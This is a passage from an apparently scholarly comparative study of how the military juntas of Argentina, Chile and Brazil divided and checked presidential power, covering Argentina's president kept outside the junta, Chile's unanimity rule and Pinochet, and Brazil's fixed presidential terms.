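| March to December 1981 | Viola | Galtieri | Yes |
| December 1981 to June 1982 | Galtieri | Galtieri | No |
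| July 1982 to December 1983 | Bignone | Cristino Nicolaides | Yes, but the army alone chose him |

The commanders began by making an exception for Videla, who became president while keeping command of the army and his seat in the junta. Canelo attributes this to the army's predominance and to the claim that the times were exceptional. Within months, Perez Guilhou ended an otherwise friendly article by asking whether choosing a member of the junta as president contradicted the whole system of control, and whether it would make possible the kind of leader the system was meant to prevent.

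By early 1978 Videla and Massera were openly quarrelling over the postponed separation of the presidency from command of the army. Massera wanted to be president, and Videla would be a weaker rival without the army. The commanders announced a settlement that spring. Videla would serve another term as president, but as the "fourth man" outside the junta, and would hand the army to Viola. Massera would hand the navy to Admiral Armando Lambruschini. Viola took over the army on 30 July 1978, according to El Bibliote's *Roberto Eduardo Viola*, and Massera left the junta later that year.

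Massera got the separation he had pressed for but lost his own position in the settlement. He would have had to leave soon anyway, because the regulations required both him and Videla to leave the junta by March 1979, three years after they had formed it. Neither could therefore bargain to stay while the other left. Videla did better because he kept the presidency and passed command of the army to an ally.

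The best evidence that the design worked is that Videla, who was president, army commander and junta member at once, gave up the last two posts without a coup. He was under pressure from a fixed limit on terms and from Massera, a rival commander who could appeal to a rule. It is hard to say whether the rule would have been enough without Massera. Viola and Lambruschini, who succeeded them as commanders, had less control over their own officers. This made a strongman less likely, but it also made it harder for a commander to carry out what he had agreed with his colleagues.

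Videla governed for another 32 months without troops of his own. While Viola held the army's seat on the junta, the unanimity rule protected Videla well, since one friendly vote could block his removal. But Viola retired in December 1979, and Videla served the last fifteen months of his term with Galtieri in command of the army. So a president did not always need a close ally in the junta to stay in office.

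### The removal of Viola

Viola became president on 29 March 1981. He was the first to take office as the rules intended, as a retired officer with no command and no seat in the junta. Officers had fought bitterly over his nomination, and he faced a hostile junta, at first made up of Galtieri, Lambruschini and the air force commander, Omar Graffigna.

Viola remained president until 11 December 1981. Canelo attributes his fall to his political isolation, his lack of authority within the armed forces and the economic crisis, as well as the junta's control over him. His policies also weakened his position. The officers had chosen him as Videla's heir, but he tried to change the regime's direction by courting politicians, unions and employers, and he disliked the free-market programme of the previous five years.

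Accounts differ on what to call his departure. Canelo calls it an overthrow, and García Holgado calls it a dismissal by the junta. Rudolph (1985), in *Argentina*, the American University country study, lists Galtieri as taking office through the "resignation of president". There was not much difference for a president whom three men could dismiss. The commanders replaced him without needing a coup like the one Lanusse led against Onganía in 1970, which was an improvement by the regime's own standards.

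Keeping the president below the junta was an improvement, but it left him easy to overthrow. In terms of the earlier inequality for resistance to a president, an army commander who moved against Viola had a high chance of success and little to lose, because Viola had no troops and the law was on the junta's side. The army commander's vote was indispensable, and he also had the most to gain. Galtieri, who held that post, took the presidency himself and kept both the army and his seat in the junta.

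The rule about the fourth man would have reduced that temptation if the junta had enforced it. Galtieri could then have become president only by giving up command of the army, which would have left him as vulnerable as Viola. Because the commanders waived the rule, an arrangement meant to prevent a powerful president instead gave the army commander a way to take the presidency. Lanusse had done much the same in 1971, when he took over from Levingston, another president without troops.

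### Galtieri and the limits of holding three posts

Galtieri held as many offices as Videla had in 1976, but nobody seems to have thought him all-powerful. García Holgado quotes a former cabinet minister who told the political scientist Karen Remmer that "Onganía was a King, Galtieri was a Prime Minister". This is one man's impression, but it fits the rest of the evidence. The Statute gave the junta the power to make war, and its three commanders, including Galtieri, entered the Falklands war of 1982 as a group.

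While Galtieri commanded the army, the junta's unanimity rule protected him from the navy and air force, but not from his own generals. They withdrew their support after the surrender in the Falklands in June 1982, and he lost both the army command and the presidency. Each service could always replace its own member of the junta, and in this case that power checked the president more than the votes of the other two commanders did.

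It was also a check that only the army could use. The navy and air force could refuse to cooperate with a president who commanded the army, and they could encourage his rivals, but they had no vote in the decision that removed him.

### The break of June 1982

The three commanders then failed to agree on a successor. The army wanted General Reynaldo Bignone and installed him even though the navy and air force would not accept him. The other two services announced they were leaving the regime's political leadership. The newspaper La Nación printed all three services' explanations on 23 June, and Canelo quotes them.

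The navy's statement was about procedure. The navy said it had proposed a civilian as president from the start or, failing that, a retired officer. Other positions were incompatible with this, so the commanders could not reach a solution "in unanimous form". The navy would stop helping to run the "Process", as the regime called itself, but would keep its military rights and responsibilities, including those it shared with the other services.

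The air force described its decision as "strictly political". It thought the country needed a civilian president who would govern on lines agreed with representative forces. The army had rejected this, along with other ways of consulting public opinion, and attempts at conciliation had failed. The air force commander would remain in the junta only for security, defence and matters of the highest national importance, and would keep his place on the committee that directed military strategy.

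The army replied that the regulations required a retired senior officer as president. It argued that a civilian would be too constrained and would lack the strength and support to govern during a difficult transition, and it saw no civilian who was free of political commitments and had enough backing. It said it would govern alone and return the country to constitutional rule no later than the first months of 1984.

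None of these statements is quite convincing. The army relied on a rule it had set aside for Videla and again for Galtieri. Bignone was a retired general, so he belonged to the navy's second category of acceptable candidates, and the navy did not explain why it objected to him in particular. Canelo calls the navy's statement ambiguous. After a humiliating defeat, both smaller services also had good reasons to distance themselves from the government, and the breach of unanimity gave them a respectable one to cite. Their complaint was still accurate, because the rule required three votes and the army had appointed a president with one.

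The navy and the air force both preferred a civilian president. If a simple majority had been enough, as Perez Guilhou had assumed in 1976, they could have appointed one by two votes to one. The unanimity rule, which in most matters protected the smaller services from the army, here allowed the army to block a civilian. The army probably would not have obeyed a two-to-one vote, however.

The two services also gained little by holding out, since the army's interior minister, General Alfredo Saint Jean, governed in the meantime. Their only remaining form of protest was to leave, so they did, and governors, ministers, ambassadors and directors of state companies resigned in large numbers.

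In an editorial headed "The end of the Process", La Nación argued that the system of 1976 had ended along with Galtieri's government, because one service was now imposing its decisions without regard to the others. Rudolph lists "military revolt" as the way both Onganía, in 1966, and Bignone came to office. The label is strange for Bignone, who was appointed, but it reflects how far the army had gone outside the rules.

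### The Statute of September 1982

On 13 September 1982, about ten weeks after Bignone took office, the official gazette published a new Statute that brought the law into line with practice. Its third article gave the army the political leadership of the state. The army commander alone would appoint the president and could remove him "for reasons of State", the phrase the 1976 Statute had used for removal by the three commanders together.

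The three-service junta re-formed that month, with General Cristino Nicolaides for the army, Admiral Rubén Franco for the navy and Brigadier Augusto Hughes for the air force. Unlike the junta of 1976, it did not control the presidency.

On paper, Nicolaides now had more power over the presidency than any one commander had held since 1976. He did not become a strongman. The army had already promised to give up power, the war had ruined its reputation, and Bignone lifted the ban on political activity. An elected president took over in December 1983. The army had won the right to choose the president when the post had very little value, which may also be why the other services did not fight harder for that right.

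### Whether the president stayed below the junta

The system of 1976 worked as intended for about 40 of the regime's 92 months, from July 1978 until December 1981. In that period the president was outside the junta and all three services controlled him. For another 34 months the president was also the army commander, and for the rest the army alone controlled him.

Even so, the commanders avoided what they had most feared. Four generals held the presidency in under eight years. None of them was both president and army commander for more than 28 months, and none could stay on once his colleagues or his own service wanted him out. The three-year limit also forced commanders to leave the junta, even those who had built up influence there. Some of this turnover came from failure rather than from the rules, since Viola governed during an economic crisis and Galtieri lost a war. Either might have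 fallen under almost any constitution.

The exceptions to the rules all favoured the army. It twice kept a serving commander in the presidency with the other services' consent, and in 1982 it chose a president without it. The navy and air force had influence while the army wanted their cooperation, as Massera showed in 1978, but the rules gave the army no reason to want it. The division of power at the top of the state lasted a little over six years, until June 1982, if the test is whether any officer could override the others.

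Throughout that time the three commanders faced no outside check on what they did together. They had given themselves the power to make constitutional rules, and the constitution of 1853 applied only where it did not conflict with their decisions. The courts had offered some resistance under Onganía, when a federal appeals court ruled in 1967 that the regime's aims ranked no higher than the constitution's guarantees of rights. Perez Guilhou hoped that the Supreme Court, whose judges had all been appointed by the junta, would not rule the same way after 1976.

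On 18 June 1976 the commanders gave themselves the power to judge anyone who had harmed the national interest. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Argentina* (1980) objected to vague grounds such as failing to observe "basic moral principles" in public or union office. The resulting laws applied retroactively and could strip people of their property or the right to practise their profession.

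The minutes show that repression was among the subjects the commanders discussed most, and that they decided the fate of individual prisoners. The services' vetoes did not help the victims. In 1980, after the Commission had visited Argentina and examined complaints about people who had disappeared, the junta discussed what to call them. García found that it wanted to stop using "disappeared", and that after some corrections the officials settled on "request for the whereabouts of persons".

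## Chile's rule that every service must consent

In Argentina the three commanders were supposed to be unanimous when they chose or removed a president, but two votes were enough for most other decisions. The four men who seized power in Chile on 11 September 1973 soon required unanimity for every law. They were General Augusto Pinochet of the army, Admiral José Toribio Merino of the navy, General Gustavo Leigh of the air force and General César Mendoza of the Carabineros, the national police. Pinochet headed the regime until it ended in March 1990 and is probably the best-known military strongman of his time, but he could not pass a law unless the other three agreed. Scholars disagree about whether that requirement limited his power in practice.

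### How a veto differs from a majority vote

Suppose three services disagree about one question, such as how much of the economy the state should run. Each possible policy is a point on a line from 0 to 10, and each service wants the policy as close as possible to its own position. The current policy is at 6.

| Service | Preferred policy | Distance from 6 | Distance from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
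| B | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Under majority rule, A and B can move the policy to 5, because both end up closer to what they want. No later proposal can defeat 5, because B and C would vote against any lower number and A and B would vote against any higher one.

Under unanimity, C refuses and the policy stays at 6. It would also stay at 3 or at 7.5 if it had started there. From any point between 2 and 8, a move down hurts C and a move up hurts A, so one of them always objects:

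range that nobody can change = lowest preferred policy to highest preferred policy

The services can change a policy only if it lies outside that range. If the law stood at 10, for example, all three would gain from lowering it to 8. Adding a fourth member who wanted 7 would make no difference, but a member who wanted 9 would extend the blocked range to 9. The example leaves out bargaining. Real commanders can trade concessions on one law for concessions on another, so they will probably block fewer changes than the example implies.

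Unanimity protects whatever distribution of power existed when the commanders adopted it. While the members of a junta are equals, each service can use its veto to stop the others from taking extra powers, because those powers require a new law. Once an ambitious officer becomes president, though, he has reason to support the rule, even if he opposed it before, because he can veto his own removal, as Argentina's presidents could while they commanded the army.

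But if the president's term ends on a fixed day and renewing it requires everyone's consent, any one colleague can force him out by refusing. The effect of a consent rule therefore depends heavily on what happens when the members fail to agree. It also depends on which decisions need their agreement, since a president who can act by executive order has less need of new laws.

### The rules of 1973 and 1974

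On the day of the coup, the commanders announced that they had taken the "Supreme Command of the Nation". The phrase had no precedent in Chile's constitutional tradition (Barros 2002, *The Constitution of the Exception*). It left unclear how much power they had taken and how they would share it. Their first decree-law (a law they issued themselves) made Pinochet president of the junta. In the early weeks, the commanders talked of taking turns in that post.

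Cuevas (1974), in *El estatuto jurídico de la Junta de Gobierno*, describes Pinochet's title as only symbolic and ceremonial at that stage, because the four men still exercised all their powers jointly. Gustavo Cuevas, a professor of constitutional law and the junta's legislative adviser, wrote to defend the regime, but he knew its rules well and went through them article by article.

According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile*, the commanders clarified in Decree-Law 128 of November 1973 that they had taken executive, legislative and constituent power, the last being the power to make and amend a constitution. They would legislate and amend the constitution through decree-laws signed by all the members, so each commander could already block a law by refusing to sign it.

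Decree-Law 527 of June 1974, the Statute of the Junta, made unanimity a general rule and gave the executive power to Pinochet. According to Cuevas, the reasoning was that lawmaking suits a committee because it means weighing competing proposals, but an executive needs one man in charge to be effective. Chileans were also used to strong presidents, and the commanders expected a single head of state to be good for public morale.

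The division was only partial. Pinochet kept his seat in the junta and his vote on laws, and his colleagues kept a say in some executive decisions. Cuevas sorts the president's powers by how much he had to involve the other members:

| What Pinochet needed | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Nobody's consent | Issuing regulations, conducting foreign relations, declaring a state of siege against an external attack |
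| To hear the other members, but not to follow their advice | Appointing judges, pardoning individuals, deploying the armed forces |
| The junta's agreement | Appointing ministers, governors and ambassadors, ratifying treaties, declaring a state of siege over internal unrest |

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights lists judges and deployments among the matters that needed the junta's agreement. Cuevas is probably right about this, since he cites the individual articles and treats hearing the junta and obtaining its agreement as separate requirements. The difference matters because a president who only has to hear a commander can move troops over that commander's objection.

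The veto over ministers was also weaker than it looks. Pinochet needed the other commanders' agreement to appoint a minister, but the minister could stay only while he had Pinochet's confidence. Once in office, he therefore had much more reason to please Pinochet than to please the commanders who had approved him. The other commanders could run only the parts of the government that Pinochet entrusted to them. In August 1974, for example, the government set up a committee of economic ministers under another junta member.

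Cuevas compared this with Peru, where the army commander was president and the heads of the navy and air force were only ministers for their own services. He thought Chile could not have copied Peru, because Chile's commanders actually shared power. He called the unanimity rule "draconian" but thought it suited this kind of government.

The statute also ended the idea of taking turns as president. Cuevas writes that the presidency was neither elective nor rotating and did not belong permanently to any one service. It went to whoever ranked first in the junta's order of precedence. Pinochet ranked first and Merino second, and the statute set no end date for Pinochet's term.

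Leigh disliked Pinochet's growing power but accepted his presidency after Merino and Mendoza warned him that the junta would otherwise split. Leigh could have refused to sign, but the four commanders had just overthrown a government and were afraid of fighting one another, which made a veto risky to use. Decree-Law 806 gave Pinochet the title of President of the Republic on 17 December 1974.

### How a member could lose his seat

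Chile's rules for replacing junta members matter as much as the unanimity rule, because a commander whom the president can dismiss has no real veto.

When a member left permanently, the junta appointed a new commander of his service, who also took his seat. The newcomer ranked last in precedence, whichever service he came from. Cuevas saw this as proof that no service had any privilege over the others. Under the 1974 rules, if Pinochet had died, Admiral Merino would have become president and the army's new commander would have ranked fourth. This gave army generals who wanted their service to hold the presidency a good reason to keep Pinochet in office.

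Chile's junta members had no term limit like the three-year one for Argentina's commanders. In 1976 they also exempted themselves from the ordinary rules on military retirement through Decree-Law 1640. From then on, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a member's service could end only through death, resignation or some other permanent disability.

On paper, this protected all four men equally. The president could no longer remove an admiral by retiring him, and the admiral could no longer wait for the president to reach retirement age. The weak point was disability, because somebody had to judge it. According to Cuevas, Article 19 of the statute prudently dealt with doubtful cases of replacement. Four years later, the air force lost its commander on grounds of this kind.

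### What the commanders could do when they agreed

The unanimity rule did little to slow the junta in its first months, because the members agreed on what to destroy. They dissolved Congress, the Constitutional Court and the left-wing parties, suspended the other parties, cancelled the electoral rolls and put their own rectors in charge of the universities. In terms of the earlier example, these institutions lay outside the range over which the services disagreed, so no service had a reason to object.

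The commanders had promised to respect the 1925 constitution as far as circumstances allowed, but Decree-Law 788 of December 1974 shows how little that promise restrained them. It declared that every earlier decree-law that conflicted with the constitution had amended it, even if the commanders had not mentioned an amendment at the time. A lawyer could therefore no longer win a case by showing that one of those decree-laws was unconstitutional. The commanders also undertook to state openly when they amended the constitution in future. Cuevas praised this as a gain in legal certainty, and in a narrow sense it was one, but the commanders could still amend whatever they liked.

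Barros studied the institutions that might have restrained the commanders and found that none did when the commanders agreed with one another. The Supreme Court could in theory rule on whether laws were constitutional, and the comptroller general could review executive decrees. Both kept working after the coup, as did the courts that heard the *recurso de amparo*, a petition similar to habeas corpus that let a prisoner's family ask a judge to examine a detention. But the repression often took place outside the law, through secret arrests that officials could deny. A judge who accepted the denial could not order the prisoner's release.

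The commanders also changed the law to keep judges from interfering. On 12 September 1973 they decreed that the state of siege counted as a "state or time of war", which activated wartime military tribunals. Barros examines the Supreme Court's relationship with these tribunals and how the junta deliberately changed laws to deflect foreign criticism over human rights. The regime's agents killed or "disappeared" more than 3,000 people. Every commander could have refused to sign repressive laws, including the one that created the secret police, but the veto helped the victims no more than it did in Argentina.

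### The case that Pinochet ruled alone

According to the standard account, Pinochet escaped his colleagues' control within a few years of the coup. This account began with Genaro Arriagada's work in the mid-1980s on army promotions and retirements. Arriagada argued that Pinochet, by changing and manipulating the rules, could end the career of any general who might become a rival. The political scientists Karen Remmer and Arturo Valenzuela extended the argument to the whole regime. They argued that Pinochet took control of the executive and pushed the other commanders into a weak legislature that approved whatever he sent it. Other scholars interpreted the 1980 constitution as a way to keep him in power.

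This account has a lot in its favour. Pinochet controlled the budget, the ministries and the largest service, while each of the other commanders controlled one smaller force. He could also act without the junta's consent. In January 1978 he held a national vote of support for himself in response to United Nations criticism, although Leigh and Merino had objected. He called the vote by executive decree, which did not need their signatures because their veto let them block changes to the law but not his use of powers he already had.

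Chaparro and Cumplido, Chileans who watched the regime at the time, divide its first seven years into three stages in *El proceso de toma de decisiones en el contexto político militar-autoritario chileno*. At first the officers promised a return to normal institutions. From 1974 they showed that they meant to stay and remake the country. Around 1978, when Leigh was removed, the regime became a "personalist" military government that demanded unconditional loyalty to Pinochet. Chaparro and Cumplido summarise his supporters' attitude as "with Pinochet everything, without him nothing".

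They had little access to the government's inner workings, and they say they chose which decisions to study based on what information they could get. Their description is good evidence of how the regime looked from outside, and perhaps of what its civilian supporters believed, but weaker evidence of what an admiral could refuse in private.

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion from the legal texts. It found power completely concentrated in the junta and, within the junta, in the president. But the same texts required the president to obtain the other three commanders' signatures for every law. The texts alone do not show whether the commanders signed freely, out of fear or after winning concessions.

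### The junta's own records

When Barros began his research in Chile in 1992, he accepted the standard account, but he changed his mind as he worked through the regime's papers. The legislative archive alone fills more than 300 bound volumes and covers most of the laws the junta passed. For each law, it contains legal opinions, the amendments that individual commanders proposed, and reports on how far the commanders agreed at the time. A reader can therefore follow the services' arguments over a bill and compare its first draft with the final law.

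The minutes were harder to find. Barros asked for them at the end of every interview, and people told him that they did not exist or that only Pinochet had them. Then a retired official invited him to lunch and showed him a wall of black leather volumes. For three months, Barros met the official every few days at the entrance to a car park in Santiago, returned one year's volumes and took the next year's from the boot of the official's car. The minutes matched extracts he had already seen at the Constitutional Tribunal. Later he found that the library of Chile's Congress also had a set.

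These minutes are verbatim transcripts of recordings, with occasional notes that a few words were lost during a tape change. They are therefore much better evidence of who argued for what than the Argentine junta's minutes.

Barros argues from this material that Pinochet won the presidency in 1974 but never won control of lawmaking. In 1974 and 1975 the commanders fought over the rules and settled on a partial separation of powers and a requirement that decisions be unanimous, so neither Pinochet nor anyone else could change the legal system alone. When Pinochet later tried to combine executive and legislative power, the navy and air force commanders successfully resisted. Barros's 2001 article *Personalization and Institutional Constraints* makes the same case and concludes that a collective dictatorship can also be cohesive and last a long time.

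The junta's records cover only the business that came before it, while ministries and the intelligence service handled much else. Officers could settle a matter privately and then agree in the meeting. A commander who accepted a bill without comment may have supported it, or he may have decided that opposing the president was hopeless. The records also omit the bills that Pinochet never sent because he expected a refusal, so they could understate the veto's effect as well as overstate it.

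Much of the dispute arises because Arriagada and Barros studied different parts of the government. Arriagada studied the army, where Pinochet had only subordinates, while Barros studied lawmaking, where three colleagues could veto him. Both can be right about their own part, but they disagree over whether the other commanders could have refused Pinochet something he badly wanted. Barros has strong evidence that they could, because Pinochet tried to take over the legislative power and failed. He would hardly have needed to try if the junta had already approved whatever he wanted.

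### The removal of General Leigh

By 1978 Leigh openly disagreed with Pinochet about economic policy and how long the armed forces should govern. That July he told an Italian newspaper that Chile needed a timetable for returning to civilian rule. On 24 July the other three members declared him unfit to continue, removed him from the junta and forced him out of the air force.

Most accounts say Leigh was dismissed, which is more accurate than "resigned", the word the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights uses in a footnote, because he did not want to go. His colleagues removed him on the ground of disability, the only ground in the rules that required neither his death nor his consent, though he was not disabled in any ordinary sense.

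Merino and Mendoza signed Leigh's removal along with Pinochet, and their consent gave it a legal basis. If either had refused, Pinochet would have had to keep Leigh or break the junta's rules over the objection of the navy or police commander. Each member could veto laws on his own, but the other three together could remove him from the junta, and he would then lose his veto.

Merino's reasons are harder to establish. He had joined Leigh in opposing the January 1978 vote, and by removing Leigh he helped set a precedent that the others could later use against him. He may have feared a split among the services more than he feared Pinochet. Chile was close to war with Argentina in 1978, and Chaparro and Cumplido think Pinochet's government used the danger of war to get through its internal crises and strengthen his leadership.

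The junta gave command of the air force to General Fernando Matthei, who had been Pinochet's health minister since 1976. Several generals were senior to him, and military custom required them to retire when he took over. Others resigned in support of Leigh, so within days the air force had lost most of its generals. On 27 July El Cronista (1978), a government-owned daily, announced on its front page that generals and admirals gave Matthei their "total" backing. That may well have been true, since the air force generals most likely to object had already left.

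In the standard account, this is when Pinochet got rid of his last serious opponent. It certainly exposed a flaw in Chile's rules, which let three members of the junta remove the fourth and then appoint his successor. A service's veto could therefore end up with a commander chosen by the other services, which made it less independent. Argentina's rules avoided this problem by having each service choose its own commander.

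Leigh's removal made opposition look more dangerous, and it probably made Matthei more careful in his first years. But Matthei inherited Leigh's seat and vote, and the unanimity rule still applied, so Pinochet still could not make laws by himself. If Leigh had been the only obstacle, Pinochet would have been expected to go on to remove Merino or abolish the junta's legislative power, but he did neither.

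### The constitution of 1980

Within two weeks of the coup, the commanders appointed a committee to study a new constitution. It took almost five years to produce a draft. The Council of State, an advisory body of former presidents and Pinochet appointees, revised the draft and reported in July 1980. The junta then unanimously approved a final text. The main body followed the earlier drafts in many places, but the commanders substantially changed the temporary provisions, which would govern Chile until at least 1989.

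Barros argues that this text was a compromise that ended the quarrel over the junta's structure. The division of gains can be seen in the temporary provisions, as the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights describes them:

| What Pinochet gained or kept | What the other commanders kept |
|---|---|
| The presidency for eight years from March 1981, by name | Unanimity for laws and constitutional amendments |
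| The right to stand again, although the constitution barred other presidents from re-election | Consent to the appointment of service commanders |
| Power to declare a state of emergency alone | Consent to a state of siege or a declaration of war |
| Power to replace the army's member of the junta at any time | A vote on the candidate for the next presidential term |

Pinochet left the junta in 1981, and another army general took his seat. Pinochet could replace that general whenever he liked, so he still had a veto over every law, even though the change looked like a fuller separation of powers. The navy, air force and police each had a veto too, so the existing law stayed in place unless Pinochet and the other three services agreed to change it.

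The result seemed to confirm that the constitution existed to keep Pinochet in power. Barros explains the text differently. The navy and air force had refused to let Pinochet reorganise the junta, so the commanders left its organisation as it was, and outsiders saw only that he would stay for eight more years. This is a persuasive account of the rules on lawmaking, but the concessions to Pinochet were still substantial. His colleagues gave him a long term and named him in the constitution, and in return they mainly kept what they already had.

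The other junta members also got an end date for Pinochet's term. Since 1974, he could have stayed indefinitely as long as they failed to agree on an alternative. The rules that took effect in 1981 ended his term in March 1989, and he needed a new decision to continue.

The commanders put the text to a national vote on 11 September 1980, with no electoral rolls and no legal parties. Voters needed only an identity card, and blank ballots counted as votes in favour. The official result, 67 percent for and 30 percent against, is therefore weak evidence of what Chileans wanted.

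### The plebiscite of 1988

Under the constitution, the commanders-in-chief and the head of the police would unanimously propose one candidate for the next president, and voters would accept or reject him. If they accepted him, he would govern until 1997. If not, Pinochet and the junta would stay for one more year and then hold an open election.

The commanders had agreed that if they could not choose a candidate unanimously, the National Security Council would decide by simple majority. So no single service could block Pinochet's candidacy, although the unanimity rule seemed to give the navy, air force and police each that power. For this decision the council had eight members: Pinochet, the four members of the junta, the president of the Supreme Court, the chairman of the Council of State and the comptroller general. The navy, air force and police had three votes. Pinochet could count on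 at least two, his own and the army general's, because he could replace the general. His opponents would have needed two of the other three votes for a majority, and Pinochet or his government had helped appoint most of the people who held them.

Several commanders had publicly suggested that a civilian would be a better candidate, but in August 1988 they named Pinochet. They may have decided that he was the strongest candidate, or seen that a veto would only move the decision to a body where they would probably lose. Either way, a veto is weak when the procedure that follows it favours the other side.

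In 1985 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights described the powers of the new Constitutional Tribunal as very limited and pointed out that the electoral court was not operating. That September the tribunal ruled that the electoral court had to be in place for the plebiscite. Pinochet had appointed only one of the tribunal's seven members, while the Supreme Court had elected three, the National Security Council had appointed two and the junta one. The government then opened new electoral rolls and legalised opposition parties, which could send observers to the polling stations. On 5 October 1988 about 55 percent voted against Pinochet.

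Barros considers the 1988 plebiscite the clearest case of the regime being held to its own constitution, because the institutions it had set up prevented it from deciding the result alone. Comparing it with the 1980 plebiscite supports his view. Pinochet was in power both times, but his government counted the 1980 votes without electoral rolls or an electoral court, while in 1988 it had to accept a count that others could check.

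That night the government was slow to release results. Matthei, whom many had considered Pinochet's choice to command the air force after Leigh's removal, told reporters at the door of the presidential palace that the opposition seemed to have won. Matthei later said that Pinochet then asked the commanders for extraordinary powers and that they refused. He had reason to make himself look good, but his public statement is not in doubt, and it made a false count much harder to announce.

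The law also favoured the commanders who wanted to accept the result. Pinochet could declare a state of emergency alone, but he needed the junta's agreement for a state of siege. To stay in power by amending the constitution, he needed the junta's unanimous consent and then another plebiscite. These rules let his colleagues refuse him lawfully. He could still have ordered the army to ignore the rules, and it is unclear what he would have done if the other services had been weaker or his own generals more willing to support him.

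The defeat is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody in the regime could check Pinochet. It is easier to reconcile with a more modest version of the standard account, in which he dominated the army and the executive, expected to win the vote and accepted constraints that he did not think would hurt him. *General Leigh* (González 2026), a 1980s interview republished by the Chilean news site CIPER, has as its headline Leigh's prediction that Pinochet would not last until 1989. Pinochet lasted until 11 March 1990, when the extra year ended and he handed the presidency to an elected successor. He remained commander of the army until 1998, because the voters had decided only that he should not be president.

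## Fixed presidential terms in Brazil

Brazil's armed forces ruled from 1964 to 1985, but no general was president for more than six years, whereas Pinochet headed Chile's government for more than sixteen. The officers who overthrew President João Goulart in 1964 kept much of the existing constitutional system, including fixed presidential terms. Koonings (2010), in *O “exército político” brasileiro*, considers this the regime's most notable feature. As each term ran out, the military settled on a candidate and Congress elected him as a formality.

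Fixed presidential terms divided power over time. All five presidents were army generals, and the navy and air force had no veto like the one their counterparts held in Chile.

| President | In office | Camp | Who chose him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humberto Castelo Branco | April 1964 to March 1967 | Moderate | The leaders of the coup |
| Artur da Costa e Silva | March 1967 to August 1969 | Hard line | Officers who backed him as army minister, against Castelo Branco's wishes |
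| Emílio Garrastazu Médici | October 1969 to March 1974 | Hard line | The generals, in an internal consultation |
| Ernesto Geisel | March 1974 to March 1979 | Moderate | Médici, with help from two generals in his government |
| João Figueiredo | March 1979 to March 1985 | Moderate, with ties to both camps | Geisel |

The length of the presidential term changed several times. The 1967 constitution set it at four years, the 1969 amendments raised it to five, and Geisel's government raised it to six for his successor. But no president after Castelo Branco lengthened his own term.

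### Two camps in one army

The moderates had their base in the Escola Superior de Guerra, the war college where officers had developed a doctrine of national security in the 1950s. They wanted military rule to rest on laws and institutions. The hard-liners cared more about crushing the left than about legal forms. They had strong support among officers who commanded troops and, later, in the intelligence services.

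*The Military and Politics in Brazil* (Castro, 2000) draws on 200 hours of interviews with officers and finds that moderates and hard-liners also differed by generation. The moderates were mostly older and more senior. Many hard-liners had started their careers after 1935, when communists in the army led a revolt, and had learned during the Cold War to look for the enemy inside Brazil.

Neither camp was organised like a party. Castro describes two orientations within a shared authoritarian outlook, and Koonings notes that other scholars count four factions. This makes it harder to argue that the factions struck a bargain, because nobody could make an agreement on behalf of either camp.

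### Term limits as a promise between factions

Amorim Neto and Acácio argue in *Presidential Term Limits as a Credible-Commitment Mechanism* that Brazil's term limits helped to reconcile the two rival camps, although many scholars have assumed that such limits mean nothing in a dictatorship. A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because the person who makes it would find it hard to break. A general who became president in effect promised to leave on a known date. The losing camp could tolerate him because it would get another chance at the presidency without having to stage a coup.

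A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows how much such a promise can be worth. Count one presidential term as one unit of value to a faction. Let d be the value of the next term compared with the present one, w the faction's chance of winning if it fights now, and q its chance of getting each later term if it waits. K is the cost of fighting, measured in terms of office. If a faction that wins a fight keeps the presidency for good, fighting pays only if

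w / (1 − d) − K > qd / (1 − d), that is, if K < (w − qd) / (1 − d).

Suppose that w is 0.5 and d is 0.8. If the president never leaves, q is zero, and the excluded faction gains from fighting as long as its losses from the fight are worth less than 2.5 terms in office. If he has to leave and the faction has an even chance at every later term, that threshold falls to 0.5 terms, so even fairly small losses would be enough to deter it. But if the outgoing president can nearly always install an ally, q may be only 0.1, and the threshold rises to 2.1 terms. An end date therefore does little to discourage the faction from fighting unless it has a real chance at later terms.

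Amorim Neto and Acácio name three conditions that were together sufficient for Brazil to adopt term limits:

- In 1964 the armed forces gave up their habit of short interventions and decided to stay in office for the long haul.
- They had a legalist tradition, which led them to keep up a façade of constitutional government.
- Ideology and politics divided the officers.

Argentina's regime of 1966 fits this explanation. Its officers also meant to stay in power and disagreed among themselves, but they placed their own Statute above the constitution and set no end date for Onganía's presidency. Chile fits less well, because its officers took legal forms seriously, planned a long stay and quarrelled, yet Pinochet's presidency had no end date until the 1980 constitution.

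It is also doubtful that Brazil's armed forces decided in 1964 to stay in power. The US Library of Congress's Country Studies attributes their long rule to struggles inside the regime rather than a plan, and Castro writes that Castelo Branco, the first military president, at first seemed willing to honour part of his promise to restore normal politics. His term may have been fixed because most people expected a short intervention. In that case, the factions found a use for the limit only later.

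Country Studies explains the handovers more simply. The officers worried about foreign opinion and their alliance with the United States, so they avoided personal dictatorship and made each president pass power to a replacement. Brazil's constitutions of 1891 and 1946 had barred presidents from serving two terms in a row, so a general who stayed on would have broken a familiar rule. This is probably part of the answer, but any new president would have kept up appearances, so it doesn't explain why the presidents who took office in 1967 and 1974 came from the other camp.

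To test their argument, Amorim Neto and Acácio built a dataset of episodes of tension between the military and the government from 1946 to 1985, covering the elected governments before the coup and the military ones after it. They report that the data support their argument, and conclude that term limits helped to stabilise the regime by moderating conflict within the elite.

Counting tension events is a better test of term limits than pointing out that the regime lasted 21 years, but comparing the years before and after 1964 cannot isolate the limits' effect. The new rulers also purged their opponents, closed the old parties and censored the press, and any of these could have reduced open clashes. Quarrels continued despite the limits, and judging by the histories, the worst came around the successions, in 1965–66, 1969, 1973 and 1977.

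### Retirement rules for generals

In December 1965, Castelo Branco's government used a law on military retirement to stop generals from holding army commands for decades and building up followings there, which would have weakened the limit on the presidency. A general had to leave active service after four years in the top rank or twelve years as a general of any rank, even if he had not reached the age limit. The army high command, the council of four-star generals, drew up the lists for promotion to general, and the president chose from them.

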